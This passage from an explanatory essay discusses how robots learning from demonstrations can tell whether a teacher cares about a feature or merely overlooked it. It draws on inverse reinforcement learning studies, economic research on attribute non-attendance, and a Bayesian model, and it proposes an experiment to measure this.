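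The robot could also ask for a different scene. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) have the learner choose where the expert demonstrates next. It looks for the scene T in which its best policy π would, given its current uncertainty about the reward R, lose the most compared with a policy that knew R:

max over T, min over π: average over R of [best possible value in T − value of π in T]

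One example is a maze with three equally good goals. An expert in a fixed maze always goes to the nearest goal, so further demonstrations reveal nothing about the other two. When the learner could move obstacles, it found all three goals after three mazes, with two demonstrations in each. When obstacles were placed randomly, it did not find all three, and some mazes were impossible to solve.

The researchers also compared 50 demonstrations in one continuous maze with 50 spread over ten layouts. On a scale where 100 is the expert's performance, the learned reward scored 33 with the single maze, 52 with randomly chosen layouts and 68 with layouts that the learner chose. On layouts kept back for testing, the scores were 52, 53 and 71, so random variety gave no clear advantage. Adding demonstrations in the single maze did not significantly improve the result. A robot may not need an elaborate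 search to choose layouts well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that picking environments greedily, one at a time, reveals nearly as much as possible.

However, new scenes don't make an inattentive teacher pay attention. These methods assume that the expert responds to everything that affects the reward, but a teacher who isn't watching the laptop won't start because someone has moved it, unless it ends up in the way. Asking the teacher to focus on the laptop also achieves little if no sensible path goes near it.

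*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* gets around both problems by showing the user an imagined change. After a robot fails, the user demonstrates the task once. The system then looks for the smallest edit to the scene, such as a different mug colour, that would have made the robot act as the user did, and asks whether that detail should matter. It can therefore ask about a feature that was the same in every demonstration. In a study with 20 people, when the detail did matter for the assigned goal, participants correctly said so 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the robot would have learned to ignore something relevant. Still, a specific question seems much easier than an open one. In a pilot study, none of five people could pick out the relevant features better than chance without such help.

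### How often people overlook what they care about

Economists have had a similar dispute about surveys in which people choose between options with several attributes, such as price and quality. When someone's choices show no sign of being influenced by an attribute, economists call this attribute non-attendance. A common statistical model divides people into a group that gives the attribute zero weight and a group that shares one other weight, and treats the size of the zero group as the share who ignored the attribute. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that this confuses ignoring an attribute with caring only a little about it. When they let the weights vary between people, the estimated share who ignored an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to zero.

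Robots that infer inattention from behaviour could mistake a weak preference for inattention. Merker and colleagues treat attention as either high or low, so a teacher with a weak preference about the laptop could look like one who forgot it. Asking people about their reasons also gives mixed results. *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* found that some respondents had ignored an attribute because it made no difference to them, so it would also be wrong to treat everyone who ignores something as inattentive.

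Reminders can change attention, but the size of the change is hard to measure. In *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics*, which used a survey about facilities at livestock markets, one model estimated that 6.3% of respondents considered every attribute before a reminder and 18.0% did after it. Another model of the same survey estimated less than 1% both times.

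Research on planning gives some support to the variability principle. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who save mental effort by leaving objects out of their plans, but who tend to keep those that would bring a large penalty if overlooked. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits of attention and tried to recover those habits from 125 drives each, with the reward already known. This worked better for traffic cones, which carried a small penalty if hit, than for parked cars. Drivers attended to parked cars whatever their habits were, because the penalty for hitting one was so large.

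If teachers are like these drivers, they will rarely overlook what matters most to them. But demonstrating a task is different from doing it for real. A person who steadily guides a robot arm holding a cup past a laptop can see that nothing is spilling, so a lapse of attention does no harm at the time. The harm comes later, when the robot repeats the motion with a fuller cup and spills it.

### When to ask

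Bayes' rule shows how much a robot should conclude from variation. Let c be the probability, before any demonstration, that the teacher cares about a feature, and let a be the probability that a teacher who cares would still let it vary. If a teacher who doesn't care always lets it vary, then

P(cares | feature varies) = ca / (ca + 1 − c)

For coffee near a laptop, c might be 0.9. If a is 0.3, the probability that the teacher cares about the distance falls only from 0.90 to 0.73 when the distance varies. If teachers seldom lapse and a is 0.05, the probability falls to 0.31. For the distance to an apple, with c at 0.05 and a at 0.3, the probability falls below 0.02, so asking about it would almost certainly waste the teacher's time.

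In this model, variation in a feature is thus always evidence that the teacher is indifferent to it, but the evidence can be weak for features that most people care about. The other half of the variability principle is more reliable. If a feature stays constant when the scene allowed it to vary, the teacher probably controlled it, except in cases of habit. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying itself relies on this half when it treats low variance as a sign of attention.

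Asking the teacher a question is more useful than another demonstration when the teacher is likely to remain inattentive. Someone who has lost track of the laptop ten times will probably do so again, and the robot would then learn nothing from an eleventh demonstration about whether they care. A truthful yes or no would answer that, although the robot may still need a demonstration or a comparison to learn what distance to keep. Another demonstration is better if the teacher already knows what to watch and the robot needs to learn how to balance several features, or if the feature is hard to put into words. The harm a mistake could do also matters. Even a 5% chance that the teacher cares may justify asking about a knife passing near a cat, but not about which side of a plate the fork lands on.

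Nobody has measured *a*, the share of teachers who let something vary even though they care about it. Researchers could ask people in a private questionnaire what they would want from a robot carrying coffee in their own kitchen, listing the laptop among many other items so that it doesn't stand out. Some days later, the same people would give five demonstrations without any reminder of their answers. Half the people would also have to remember a list of numbers, which makes it harder to attend to everything. The objects would move between demonstrations so that every feature had a chance to vary. With 60 teachers who had said they cared about the laptop, the estimate of *a* would be accurate to within about 12 percentage points.

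The same recordings could then train four robots. The first would assume that the teacher doesn't care about a feature that varies, the second would give varying features less weight without asking, the third would ask whether the feature matters, and the fourth would receive more demonstrations without any guidance. If the teachers who care keep the cup clearly further from the laptop than the indifferent ones do, even while remembering numbers, the variability principle is good enough for most purposes. If the two groups' movements overlap heavily and only the robot that asks can tell the groups apart, Merker and colleagues are right that the answer has to come from the teacher.
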